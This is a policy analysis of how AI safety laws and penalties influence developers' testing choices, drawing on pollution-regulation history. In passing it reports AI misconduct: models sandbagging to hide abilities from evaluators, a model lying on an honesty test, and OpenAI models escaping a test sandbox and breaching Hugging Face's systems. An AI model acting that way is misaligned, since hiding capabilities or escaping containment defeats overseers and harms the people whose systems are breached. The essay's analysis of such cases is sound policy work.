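The AI Act's maximum fine is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million (Article 101), so a company needs a turnover above €4 billion before that fine makes B worthwhile. With a larger or smaller company, the chance of inspection has to change too:

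| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of inspection above which B is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| €500 million or less | €15 million | 80% |
| €4 billion | €120 million | 10% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 4% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | 1.3% |

On these figures, the EU's fines are large enough to influence the biggest developers but too small to influence a start-up. The table overstates the fines' effect, however, because the Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and will rarely impose the maximum. If it usually imposed a quarter of the maximum, a company would need a turnover of €16 billion before B was worth its cost at a 10% chance of inspection. Losing access to the European market could cost a large developer far more than a fine.

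The reviewer's knowledge matters at least as much as the penalty. Suppose the reviewer reads a paper showing that method A misses hidden abilities, and A's chance of acceptance falls from 70% to 30%. B then becomes worthwhile at a penalty of about €46 million. But if A's chance stays at 70% and the reviewer accepts B only 60% of the time because it is new, no penalty makes B worthwhile.

The cost of delay can outweigh everything else in the model. If B has a 10% chance of finding a danger that A would miss, and the resulting delay would cost €50 million, B's expected cost rises by €5 million. The penalty would then have to exceed €320 million for B to be the cheaper choice. A developer that thinks only about the regulator would count the discovery as a cost and prefer the test that finds less, while one that cares about the danger for its own sake, or fears being sued over it, would count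 the discovery as a benefit.

### When nobody knows exactly where the line is

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), by the law-and-economics scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee, shows that uncertainty about what a vague legal duty requires can make people take too much care as well as too little. They may take too much because extra care lowers their chance of being found at fault, or too little because careless people sometimes escape liability.

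The same fine can lead developers to use stronger methods or the cheapest acceptable ones. Suppose a developer that falls short faces an expected penalty of €8 million (a 10% chance of inspection times a fine of €80 million), and the reviewer judges developers by how much they spend on testing.

- If everyone knows the reviewer wants €5 million of testing, the developer spends exactly €5 million.
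- If the figure could be anything from €4 million to €6 million, each extra million in that range cuts the chance of falling short by 50 percentage points and saves €4 million. The developer spends €6 million to be safe.
- If the figure could be anything from zero to €10 million, each extra million cuts the chance by only 10 points and saves €0.8 million. The developer spends nothing and takes its chances.

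The average demand is €5 million in every case. Spending is a crude measure of quality, but the example shows how sensible people could disagree about whether vague duties work because they are picturing different amounts of vagueness.

It also suggests that a regulator with a very vague duty could get developers to take more care by publishing some guidance, without raising fines. Proposals to set criteria for the state of the art would help do this. If guidance removed all the uncertainty, however, developers would have no reason to do more than the stated amount. Nobody should try to fine-tune the level of uncertainty, since firms are entitled to know what the law requires of them, but this is a point in favour of guidance that gives examples and leaves the duty open.

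### The tugs without radios

American negligence law has long had a duty of this open kind. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed forecasts that had persuaded other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owners pointed out that hardly any company supplied its tugs with radios.

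The appeals court still held the tugs at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide what care requires. Following common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. An AI developer sued for negligence could not win just by showing that its competitors also relied on transcript audits.

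The case is a weaker example of judges forcing a new technology on an industry than its reputation suggests. The trial judge had found that nearly all coastal tugs already carried radios. The owners hadn't supplied them, but the masters they employed thought radios worth buying with their own money.

A radio was also cheap and widely available, and a judge could understand without an expert why a forecast helps a ship. Fine-tuning a model on worked answers is a less obvious precaution, and experts would disagree about whether it would have caught the fault. A claimant would also have to suffer a loss and trace it to the missing test. The prospect of such a case can still influence a developer, mostly by making its lawyers wary of relying on common practice.

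### When one firm's improvement becomes everyone's duty

Soviet factory managers who beat their production targets often received higher targets the next year, so many held output back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The EU's state-of-the-art duty gives developers a similar incentive not to disclose an expensive test, because publishing it could make it part of the standard they have to meet. If the test costs €4 million a year to run, publishing it could cost the developer €20 million over five years. A company that anticipated this might not fund the research at all, which would be harder to notice.

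*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a deliberate ratchet. The regulator would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks and review those standards periodically, never lowering the level of protection. A developer that demonstrates stronger measures could lead the regulator to require more of all developers in the next cycle.

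There is little sign so far that developers hide safety methods for this reason. Anthropic staff helped publish the results of the contest that exposed the weakness of the kind of sandbagging audit the company uses. But that was in 2025, before the EU's AI Office had enforcement powers, so the incentive had barely taken effect.

Regulators could weaken the ratchet by rewarding the developer that first adopts a stronger method. California's SB 813, signed in 2026, sets up independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems. According to a California Assembly analysis, they can judge whether a system goes "above and beyond" minimum compliance. A developer could show such a finding to customers and insurers. Ball (2025) proposes a larger reward: protecting developers that opt into private certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This would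 remove some of the pressure that negligence law puts on certified firms, so the certifiers would have to be stricter than the courts they partly replaced. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejects any such protection.

Research from outside the companies is a more dependable answer. The blueprint draws its standards from independent research and government analysis as well as developers' practice, so a firm that kept a better method to itself would delay its adoption but probably not block it. The blueprint also lets the regulator relax a technical requirement when the science improves, provided the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. A developer that found a cheaper test of equal strength would then have a strong reason to publish it. The regulator would still face the measurement problem, because it would need a way to compare the safety margins before and after the change.

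### From reasonable care to "publish and follow"

California nearly enacted a *T.J. Hooper* duty for AI in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill's two main parts would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers if their failure to take reasonable care caused harm. The bill would also have required a yearly independent audit, according to the California Legislature's summary.

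Judge Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that moving from method A to method B costs an extra $3 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so a developer that kept method A would be careless, whatever its competitors did. (Britain's "reasonably practicable" test is stricter still.)

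Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". This is a fair criticism of the bill's compute threshold but an odd one of reasonable care, a standard that judges have applied to new technology for generations without anyone amending it.

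Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended transparency combined with independent checks, and it led to SB 53. Laws since then have mostly required developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and that New York's legislators dropped one from their bill after fierce opposition.

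| Bill or law | Status | Main duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Yearly audit |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Publish a framework and follow it | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Publish a framework and follow it | As in SB 53 |
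| Illinois SB 315 | Approved, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Compulsory |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Have a framework that licensed verifiers assess | Compulsory |

The result of the cost model changes under a duty to publish and follow. The developer complies by writing method A into its framework and using it. A reviewer who thinks A is weak has no basis for rejecting it, so the chance of acceptance is close to 100% for both methods and B is never worth its extra €3 million. Even if a reviewer could reject A, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so moving from A to B would save the developer only $250,000 if inspection were certain.

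### The complaint that no law requires adequate practices

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It adds that all three leading developers have weakened their own commitments or found ways around them over the last two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

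The first claim is right about SB 53 and similar laws, though ordinary negligence law still applies to developers that cause harm. The claim is too strong for proposed laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would assess under the federal draft whether a developer's framework is adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks". Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a narrower and better objection in a statement on a bill from the same two sponsors, which is that the developer would still decide for itself whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh the costs.

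The group gives no examples to support its claim about broken commitments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites several from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it had no definitive evidence of High capability and applied the classification as a precaution. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then called for safeguards against misalignment as well, and that OpenAI didn't fully apply them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act alone over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

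OpenAI had already changed the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as bringing stronger requirements for reducing severe risks, which could also be true if the two descriptions refer to different clauses.

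Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then said later that Google had done additional ones.

xAI's framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. That could be luck, but it is also what one would expect from a company aiming only to meet the limit.

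Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, objects that Anthropic had presented the earlier policy as unconditional, whatever other companies did.

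Gallagher quotes a more revealing reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to it. His account is still first-hand support for counting delay among the drawbacks of a better test.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed their pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel shares those concerns. The changes are on the public record, so the panel's leanings mainly affect how seriously it takes them.

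### Two documents, one for the law

Developers' responses to SB 53 are the clearest evidence of minimal sufficient compliance. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California and EU rules. Its Preparedness Framework still contains the internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

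One advantage of the arrangement is that a company can promise more in the voluntary document than it would in an enforceable one, but a regulator can enforce only what the legal document contains.

None of this shows that developers' tests got worse, because a company can improve its elicitation in the same month that it withdraws a promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute also found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Developers can also tighten their frameworks after an incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several safety practices in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

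Dean Ball, who proposed the certification scheme, defends SB 53's lack of prescription on the ground that the technology changes too fast. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details but doesn't accept that developers must therefore write them, since accountants have long worked to standards that the audited companies don't set. Kaplan's explanation supports Gallagher. If Anthropic gave up its promise because competitors hadn't made the same one, a minimum requirement that applied to all of them would remove that reason.

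California is moving in this direction. SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI breach, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, now calls that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, a state report recommended that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced AB 1, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises as SB 53 with real enforcement and evaluators embedded in the companies.

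An embedded evaluator would bring the chance of inspection close to 100%. In the cost model, method B would then save the developer money at any penalty above €12 million, a tenth of the earlier figure. That holds only if the evaluator is allowed to reject method A as too weak. An evaluator who could check only whether the developer had followed its own framework would have to accept method A, however often they inspected.

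## Evidence from pollution control on which rules bring in new technology

Power companies and oil refiners have also had to choose between a better method and the cheapest one that met the rules. The United States has changed how it regulates their pollution several times since 1970, and economists have measured how invention and adoption changed in response. This is the most direct evidence on how the design of a rule affects technology, though very little of it compares rules that prescribe a method with rules that leave the method open.

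### Three rules for sulphur dioxide

Coal smoke contains sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A power plant can emit less sulphur dioxide by burning coal with less sulphur, cleaning the coal before burning it, or fitting a scrubber, which usually uses wet limestone to absorb the gas from the exhaust.

| Rule | What it required | Freedom of method |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 standard | New plants could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat | Wide |
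| 1979 standard | New plants also had to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would have produced | Narrow: in practice, a scrubber |
| 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act | From 1995, plants needed an allowance for each ton they emitted, and could buy and sell allowances | Wide |

All three rules set a result, but economists usually class the 1979 standard as "command and control" because new plants had no practical way to meet it without a scrubber. In this way it resembles the requirement that drivers be able to see in the dark. The standard didn't specify a scrubber design, so anyone could still try to build a better one.

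### Patents followed regulation

British power stations used scrubbers commercially from 1926. In 1971 only three scrubbers were running in the United States, although the federal government had funded research since 1955. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) used 2,681 American patents on controlling sulphur dioxide to trace what changed. Inventors filed no more than four a year until the late 1960s, but at least 76 every year after Congress provided for national standards in 1970.

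The dates of laws and serious proposals accounted for 39% of the variation in patenting, while public research spending accounted for 4%. In a more carefully selected set of 1,237 patents, the figure for laws and proposals rose to 64%. These percentages probably overstate regulation's influence slightly, because the researchers had to choose how many years each law would count as an influence, but the jump from four patents to 76 doesn't depend on that choice.

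Hounshell and other co-authors also found that new technologies for controlling nitrogen oxides appeared in Japan, Germany and the United States only after governments there imposed strict limits.

The scrubber's early history is discouraging for AI safety. A working method existed for 45 years, and the government funded more research on it, but American plants hardly used it until a rule gave them a reason to.

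### From cheaper scrubbers to better ones

Economic theory predicted that tradable allowances would encourage more invention than the 1979 standard had. But the average number of relevant American patents granted fell from 71 a year in 1979–1991 to 66 a year in 1992–1997. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) used data on 180 scrubbers to examine whether the purpose of the patented inventions had changed.

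Popp first estimated how much useful knowledge existed when each scrubber was installed. A patent takes time to spread and later becomes obsolete, so s years after its grant it counts for

e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))).

This weight peaks at about 0.48 after four years. Popp then estimated how the total affected the share of sulphur dioxide a scrubber removed and the cost of running it.

| Effect of one new patent after four years | Granted before 1990 | Granted in the 1990s |
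|---|---|---|
| Share of sulphur dioxide removed | Up 0.0003 percentage points | Up 0.024 percentage points |
| Yearly operating cost of a scrubber | Down $4,077 | Down $6,445 |

Individual patents have small effects that add up. Sixty-six patents from the 1990s raised pollution removal by about 1.6 percentage points. Seventy-one patents from the earlier period had almost no effect on removal but cut operating costs by about $290,000 a year, nearly a tenth of the average operating cost.

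Both the 1979 standard and the 1990 law rewarded cheaper operation, but only the 1990 law rewarded removing extra sulphur dioxide. Suppose a plant's coal would produce 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. Raising removal from 90% to 95% would prevent another 5,000 tons of emissions. The plant earned nothing for this under the 1979 standard, but under the 1990 law it could sell 5,000 allowances, worth $500,000 at $100 each, roughly the price they fell to in the 1990s.

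The scrubbers that plants bought fit this explanation. Of the 41 installed under the 1979 standard, 18 were rated at exactly 90% removal and only seven were rated higher. Of the 26 installed under the 1990 law, 19 removed at least 95%. The cluster at 90% is what we would expect if plants did just enough to comply, much like xAI's model, which lied 49% of the time under a 50% limit.

Popp considered whether inventors in the 1970s had already found ways to improve sulfur dioxide removal that plants hadn't yet installed. The result changed little when he assumed much slower diffusion, so that those patents had their greatest effect in the 1990s. But his measure of post-1990 knowledge starts at zero in 1990 and then grows, so it could also pick up anything else that improved during those years. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell report that the best scrubbers already removed 95% in 1989, so plants in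 the 1990s may partly have been buying technology that had been on the market for a while.

If so, the lesson for research uptake is stronger, because a 90% removal requirement would have kept plants from using a better method that already existed. Popp also found that plants with their own minimum removal requirement installed scrubbers about half a percentage point less efficient than others, after allowing for their circumstances, and concluded that such requirements had fallen behind the technology.

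### Was the 1979 standard bad for scrubbers?

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell interpret the same history as a success for the older kind of rule. Most of the improvement in pollutant removal and capital cost came before 1990, and the cost of building a standard scrubber halved over twenty years. Data from 88 plants also show that operators learned from experience, with operating costs falling by 17% each time the total electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers doubled.

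Trading, however, reduced demand for scrubbers. In 1995, plants made more than half their cuts by changing fuel. Firms had spent the 1980s developing cheaper "dry" scrubbers because they expected Congress to require some treatment at every plant. The 1990 law let companies burn low-sulphur coal at many plants and use highly efficient wet scrubbers at a few, and the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared.

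The evidence on costs is less clear. Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, found no significant progress under the earlier rules. Popp thinks this is because Bellas used the passage of time to measure technical change, although inventive effort rose and fell. Lange and Bellas (2005), in *Technological change for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under market-based regulation*, found that scrubber costs dropped once under the 1990 law but did not keep falling. In a later paper, *Policy Innovation Impacts on Scrubber Electricity Usage*, they call the evidence on the switch to market-based rules mixed.

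The 1979 standard brought a technology into use and made it cheaper, but then gave plants little reason to go beyond 90%. This fits the worry that naming a method helps its first adoption but hinders its replacement. The standard also suppressed an alternative, cleaning coal before burning it. Patents on coal cleaning had grown quickly in the early 1970s but collapsed after 1979, because cleaning removed less than 30% of the sulphur and could no longer satisfy the rule at a new plant. They didn't recover when the 1990 law allowed the method again. The rule probably steered inventors towards the stronger technology in this case, but they might not have returned to coal cleaning even if it had turned out to be more promising.

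American law also had something close to a state-of-the-art duty. From 1977, major new sources of pollution had to use the "best available control technology". At first, states decided case by case what that meant, weighing pollution against costs and local jobs. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reversed the order of the analysis, so that applicants had to start with the most stringent technology available and could move to the next only if they showed that the first was technically or economically infeasible. None of these studies isolates the effect of that change. A similar rule would nevertheless fill a gap in the EU's AI code, which doesn't expressly require developers to explain why they rejected a stronger method.

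### Which refineries stopped needing lead

Studies of adoption measure research uptake more directly than studies of patents, because people can patent inventions that nobody uses. The economist Raphael Calel found in 2020 that British companies in the EU's carbon market did more low-carbon research and patenting than similar companies outside it, but did not clearly reduce their carbon emissions per unit of output in the short run.

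Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed 378 American oil refineries from 1971 to 1995, while the government phased lead out of petrol. Refiners had used lead to raise octane cheaply, which keeps fuel from igniting too early. A process called isomerisation also raises octane, and refineries had few other reasons to install it, so its spread is a good measure of how they responded to the rules.

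The EPA limited leaded petrol to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon in 1982, 0.5 grams in 1985 and 0.1 grams in 1986. From late 1982 to the end of 1987, a refinery that used less lead than the limit could sell the difference to another refinery. Before and after that period, each refinery had to meet the limit by itself.

When the limits were 10% stricter, refineries adopted isomerisation at a rate about 40% higher. The lead rules could explain virtually all of the adoption. Permit trading mostly changed which refineries adopted it. Those that could comply cheaply became relatively more likely to, while small, simple refineries became much less likely to because they could buy permits instead. Newell and Rogers, in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that trading and banking permits saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

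Neither version of the lead rule named a method, so this study can't show how isomerisation would have spread if the EPA had required it. Trading was useful for lead because the aim was to reduce the total, so a clean refinery could make up for a dirty one. That benefit doesn't apply to AI, because a careful developer's safeguards don't cancel out weapons advice from another company's model. If AI developers could trade permits, the ones to worry about would be those that bought them, as the small, simple refineries did.

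### Weak codes and badly aimed freedom

In the clearest study of more prescriptive rules, the economists Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins compared how energy prices, insulation costs and state building codes affected insulation in new American homes from 1979 to 1988. The codes had no discernible effect. Higher energy prices increased insulation, and a fall in the cost of insulation increased it about three times as much as an equal percentage rise in energy prices.

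One possible reason is that many codes required less insulation than builders were already using. Another is that Jaffe and Stavins measured the differences between states' codes too crudely. If the first explanation is right, we can learn little from the study about prescription itself. A law that required every frontier developer to run a transcript audit would likewise have no effect on Anthropic, which already runs one.

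Letting companies choose their method can also fail. Montgomery and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Maximilian Auffhammer and Ryan Kellogg of American rules on petrol content that aimed to reduce ozone. The federal rules let refiners choose which compounds to remove. Refiners chose the cheapest to remove, which contributed relatively little to ozone, and air quality didn't improve. California required refiners to remove particular, more harmful compounds, and ozone fell there.

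This is probably the best evidence here for a specific rule over a flexible one. The specific rule depended on regulators knowing which compounds caused the most ozone, and chemists could tell them. The federal rules also measured the wrong result, so a flexible limit weighted by each compound's tendency to form ozone might have worked too.

### Limits that no existing technology could meet

A technology-forcing standard sets a limit beyond what available technology can achieve, so firms have to develop something new. The best-known example is the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required cuts of about 90% in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 1975. The historian Lee Vinsel, whom Montgomery and colleagues quote, calls its limits "perhaps the toughest technology-forcing standards in U.S. history".

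Carmakers said they couldn't comply in time, and in 1973 the EPA gave them another year. Its interim limits were still strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters, devices that turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. The emissions limits didn't prescribe a method, but they led to a specific rule about petrol. Because lead ruins a converter, the government required most petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974.

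California tried something similar in 1990, when it required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales by 1998 and 10% by 2003. Manufacturers couldn't produce battery cars at a price that enough people would pay, and in 1996 the state dropped the 1998 target. Engineers had been working on exhaust catalysts since the 1950s, so the technology was already fairly close when the 1970 law pushed them to finish it, whereas batteries still needed much more development.

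A strict limit on new products can also leave old ones in use. Montgomery and colleagues describe a study of American limits on diesel engines, which made new engines much cleaner but didn't apply to trucks already on the road. Haulage companies' environmental performance continued to vary widely, partly because some bought new trucks sooner than others. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Technology Diffusion* (Stavins, Snyder and Miller, 2003) examined a cleaner way to make chlorine, separating adoption at existing plants from plant closures. It found that regulation helped the cleaner process mainly by encouraging plants with older equipment to close.

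AI developers replace their main models much faster than haulage companies replace trucks, so this should matter less for models that run on a developer's own servers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using that model indefinitely.

### Stringency, flexibility and certainty

People often credit one feature of a rule with an effect that another feature caused. Stringency is how much more the rule demands than firms already do. Flexibility is how many ways firms have to comply. Certainty is how confident firms can be that the rule will take effect, last and be enforced.

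| Change | Stringency | Flexibility | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 scrubber standard | Rose for new plants | Fell | Probably rose, after years of lawsuits over the 1971 standard |
| 1990 sulphur dioxide law | Rose for old plants, but the 90% removal rule ended | Rose | Rose, after a decade of failed bills |
| Lead limits, 1979 to 1988 | Rose in steps | Rose in 1982, fell in 1988 | Not measured |

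Kerr and Newell come closest to separating the effect of stringency from that of flexibility. They calculated how strict the limit was for each refinery in each year, while permission to trade began and ended on different dates. A general trend in the industry could have produced their result only if it had reversed at the right moment.

The sulphur dioxide studies can't separate the two as well. Bellas and Lange, in *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation*, point out that the 1990 law made scrubbers compete with other methods but also extended the limits to old plants, which gave scrubber makers more possible customers. Either change could have encouraged better scrubbers. Popp's regressions control for the rules each plant faced, but they can't show what would have happened if Congress had kept the scrubber requirement and raised it to 95%.

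The best evidence on how regulatory certainty affects invention is a burst of patents in 1988, when no new law had passed. Experts whom Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell interviewed attributed it to the expectation that Congress would soon act on acid rain. Expecting a rule can therefore stimulate invention. But the makers of dry scrubbers invested on that expectation and lost their market, which might make later inventors more cautious.

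Earlier case studies differ on how predictable policy should be. One found that unpredictable policy discourages inventors. In another, from 1985, Nicholas Ashford and colleagues concluded that too much uncertainty stops innovation, but that too little "will stimulate only minimum compliance technology". ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists twelve conditions that affect whether firms respond to regulation with new technology, and recommends that regulators set long-term goals where those conditions are favourable.

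Stringency has the strongest evidence of the three. Flexibility affected who adopted a method and what inventors tried to improve, but a flexible rule that required little gave firms little reason to change. Most public debate about AI rules concerns flexibility.

### Whether AI developers would respond in the same way

Applying this evidence to AI requires four premises.

1. Strict requirements brought better pollution controls into use. The studies of scrubbers and lead support this well, although none is a randomised experiment.
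2. An AI regulator can measure whether a developer has met a strict requirement.
3. Somebody would profit from inventing better safety methods once the requirement existed.
4. Researchers could tell whether the requirement had worked.

The second premise is the weakest. The 1990 law required plants to measure their sulphur dioxide continuously, which made it possible for them to sell allowances for the tons they avoided emitting. Car emissions are harder to check, as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests showed. Nobody can measure a reduction in the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon, and a limit isn't strict in practice if nobody can measure compliance with it, however low the limit is.

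A regulator could measure some parts of AI safety, such as how many hours a skilled red team needs to break a safeguard or how many seconds a developer takes to halt a model. It could then reward improvement beyond the minimum, as the allowance market did. This wouldn't work for sandbagging, because a better test may simply produce a worse score.

The third premise depends on who invents the methods. The number of American scrubber vendors grew from one to sixteen in the 1970s, and each wanted to sell its design to every power company. Frontier AI developers, however, build many of their own safety methods and gain little when a rival adopts them. The closest equivalents to scrubber vendors are independent evaluators and China's compliance vendors. Rules that gave them customers might encourage them to compete on quality, but they would compete on price instead if the regulator accepted any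 test.

AI safeguards and tests also get weaker with age, as attackers and models improve. Sulphur dioxide doesn't adapt to scrubbers, so a plant held to an old 90% standard still removed 90% of it. Freezing an AI safety method could therefore do considerably more harm than freezing a scrubber's design did.

On the fourth premise, patents would be a poor guide because researchers rarely patent safety methods. Dated papers and system cards could partly replace them, though companies choose what to publish. The small number of developers is a harder problem, whereas Kerr and Newell had data on 378 refineries. Suppose five developers worked under one kind of rule and five under another, and four of the first group adopted a new test but only one of the second. Even if the rules made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

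Popp could study scrubbers in such detail because American power plants had to report their equipment, its removal efficiency and its operating costs every year on a standard government form. AI regulators could collect similar records of which tests and safeguards each developer used on each model. Researchers would then have more observations, although they would learn less from several models made by one company than from the same number made by different companies.

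## How rules are kept up to date

By 1989 the best American scrubbers removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide from coal smoke, but the 1979 standard, still in force, did not require new power plants to remove more than 90%. Legislators and regulators have several ways to keep requirements from falling behind technology. These methods differ in who can start a change, how long it takes and what tends to go wrong.

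### Review clauses and expiry dates

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule at a set time or after a set event. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting in January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

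These reviews are scheduled, so nobody has to campaign for them, but they produce only a report. If the department finds that 10^26 operations no longer identifies the most capable models, the threshold stays the same until the legislature passes another bill, which usually takes most of a year.

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it. Legislators may renew an old rule because they haven't finished the new one. In 2021 the EU gave messaging services a temporary exemption from its privacy rules so they could scan for images of child abuse. It was due to expire in August 2024, but legislators hadn't agreed on a permanent law in time, so they extended the exemption to April 2026.

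Expiry dates suit named methods better than general duties, because letting a safety duty lapse could be worse than keeping an old one. For example, a regulator could set a two-year requirement to audit transcripts for sandbagging, alongside a permanent duty to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. If nobody could justify the audits after two years, developers could stop doing them but would still have the permanent duty.

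### Living documents

A living document is guidance that its publisher intends to revise often, without new legislation. The publisher can start a revision at any time and finish it in weeks, but it can also leave the document unchanged for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described its January 2023 AI risk framework as a living document and planned a formal review with outside experts by 2028.

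Frequent revision makes it harder for officials to know which version of the guidance applied to a model. For example, a developer might test a model for three months and release it on 20 February, before the guidance changes on 1 March. Publishers can easily solve this by dating each version and keeping the old ones online.

Guidance can only explain existing duties. In October 2026, 15 months after the EU code, the European Commission published a checklist on risk responsibility. The checklist interprets the code without changing its text, so its recommendations can't go beyond what the code's wording allows.

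### Delegated powers and emergency updates

A legislature can also let an agency change specified details of a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations by adopting a "delegated act". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, then have three months to object and can extend this by three more. Including drafting and consultation beforehand, the whole process seems likely to take about a year.

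In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for a higher threshold or another way to narrow the group of companies covered. The amended act still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission may have good reasons for not yet using its delegated power to change it, but an agency can leave such a power unused for bad reasons too. The Commission also can't use this power to rewrite the four duties in Article 55.

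American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite and respond to comments, and then defend the final rule in court. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant safety standard. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that such procedures may be too burdensome for AI because the technology changes much faster than agencies work. They add that Congress would first have to pass a law giving an agency the power to approve models.

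Emergency powers are faster, but an agency that skips the usual consultation gives opponents an obvious ground for challenging the rule. OSHA can issue a temporary standard that takes effect at once if workers face "grave danger", and it then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. In November 2021 it used this power to require Covid vaccination or testing at large employers. The Supreme Court blocked the standard ten weeks later because it thought OSHA had probably exceeded its authority.

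An emergency update also can't help much when the law doesn't cover the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the AI Act could be enforced in this case, because the act generally exempts testing before a model's release. An emergency update to the code would not have removed that doubt, since the code only spells out duties already in the act.

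### Dated and undated references

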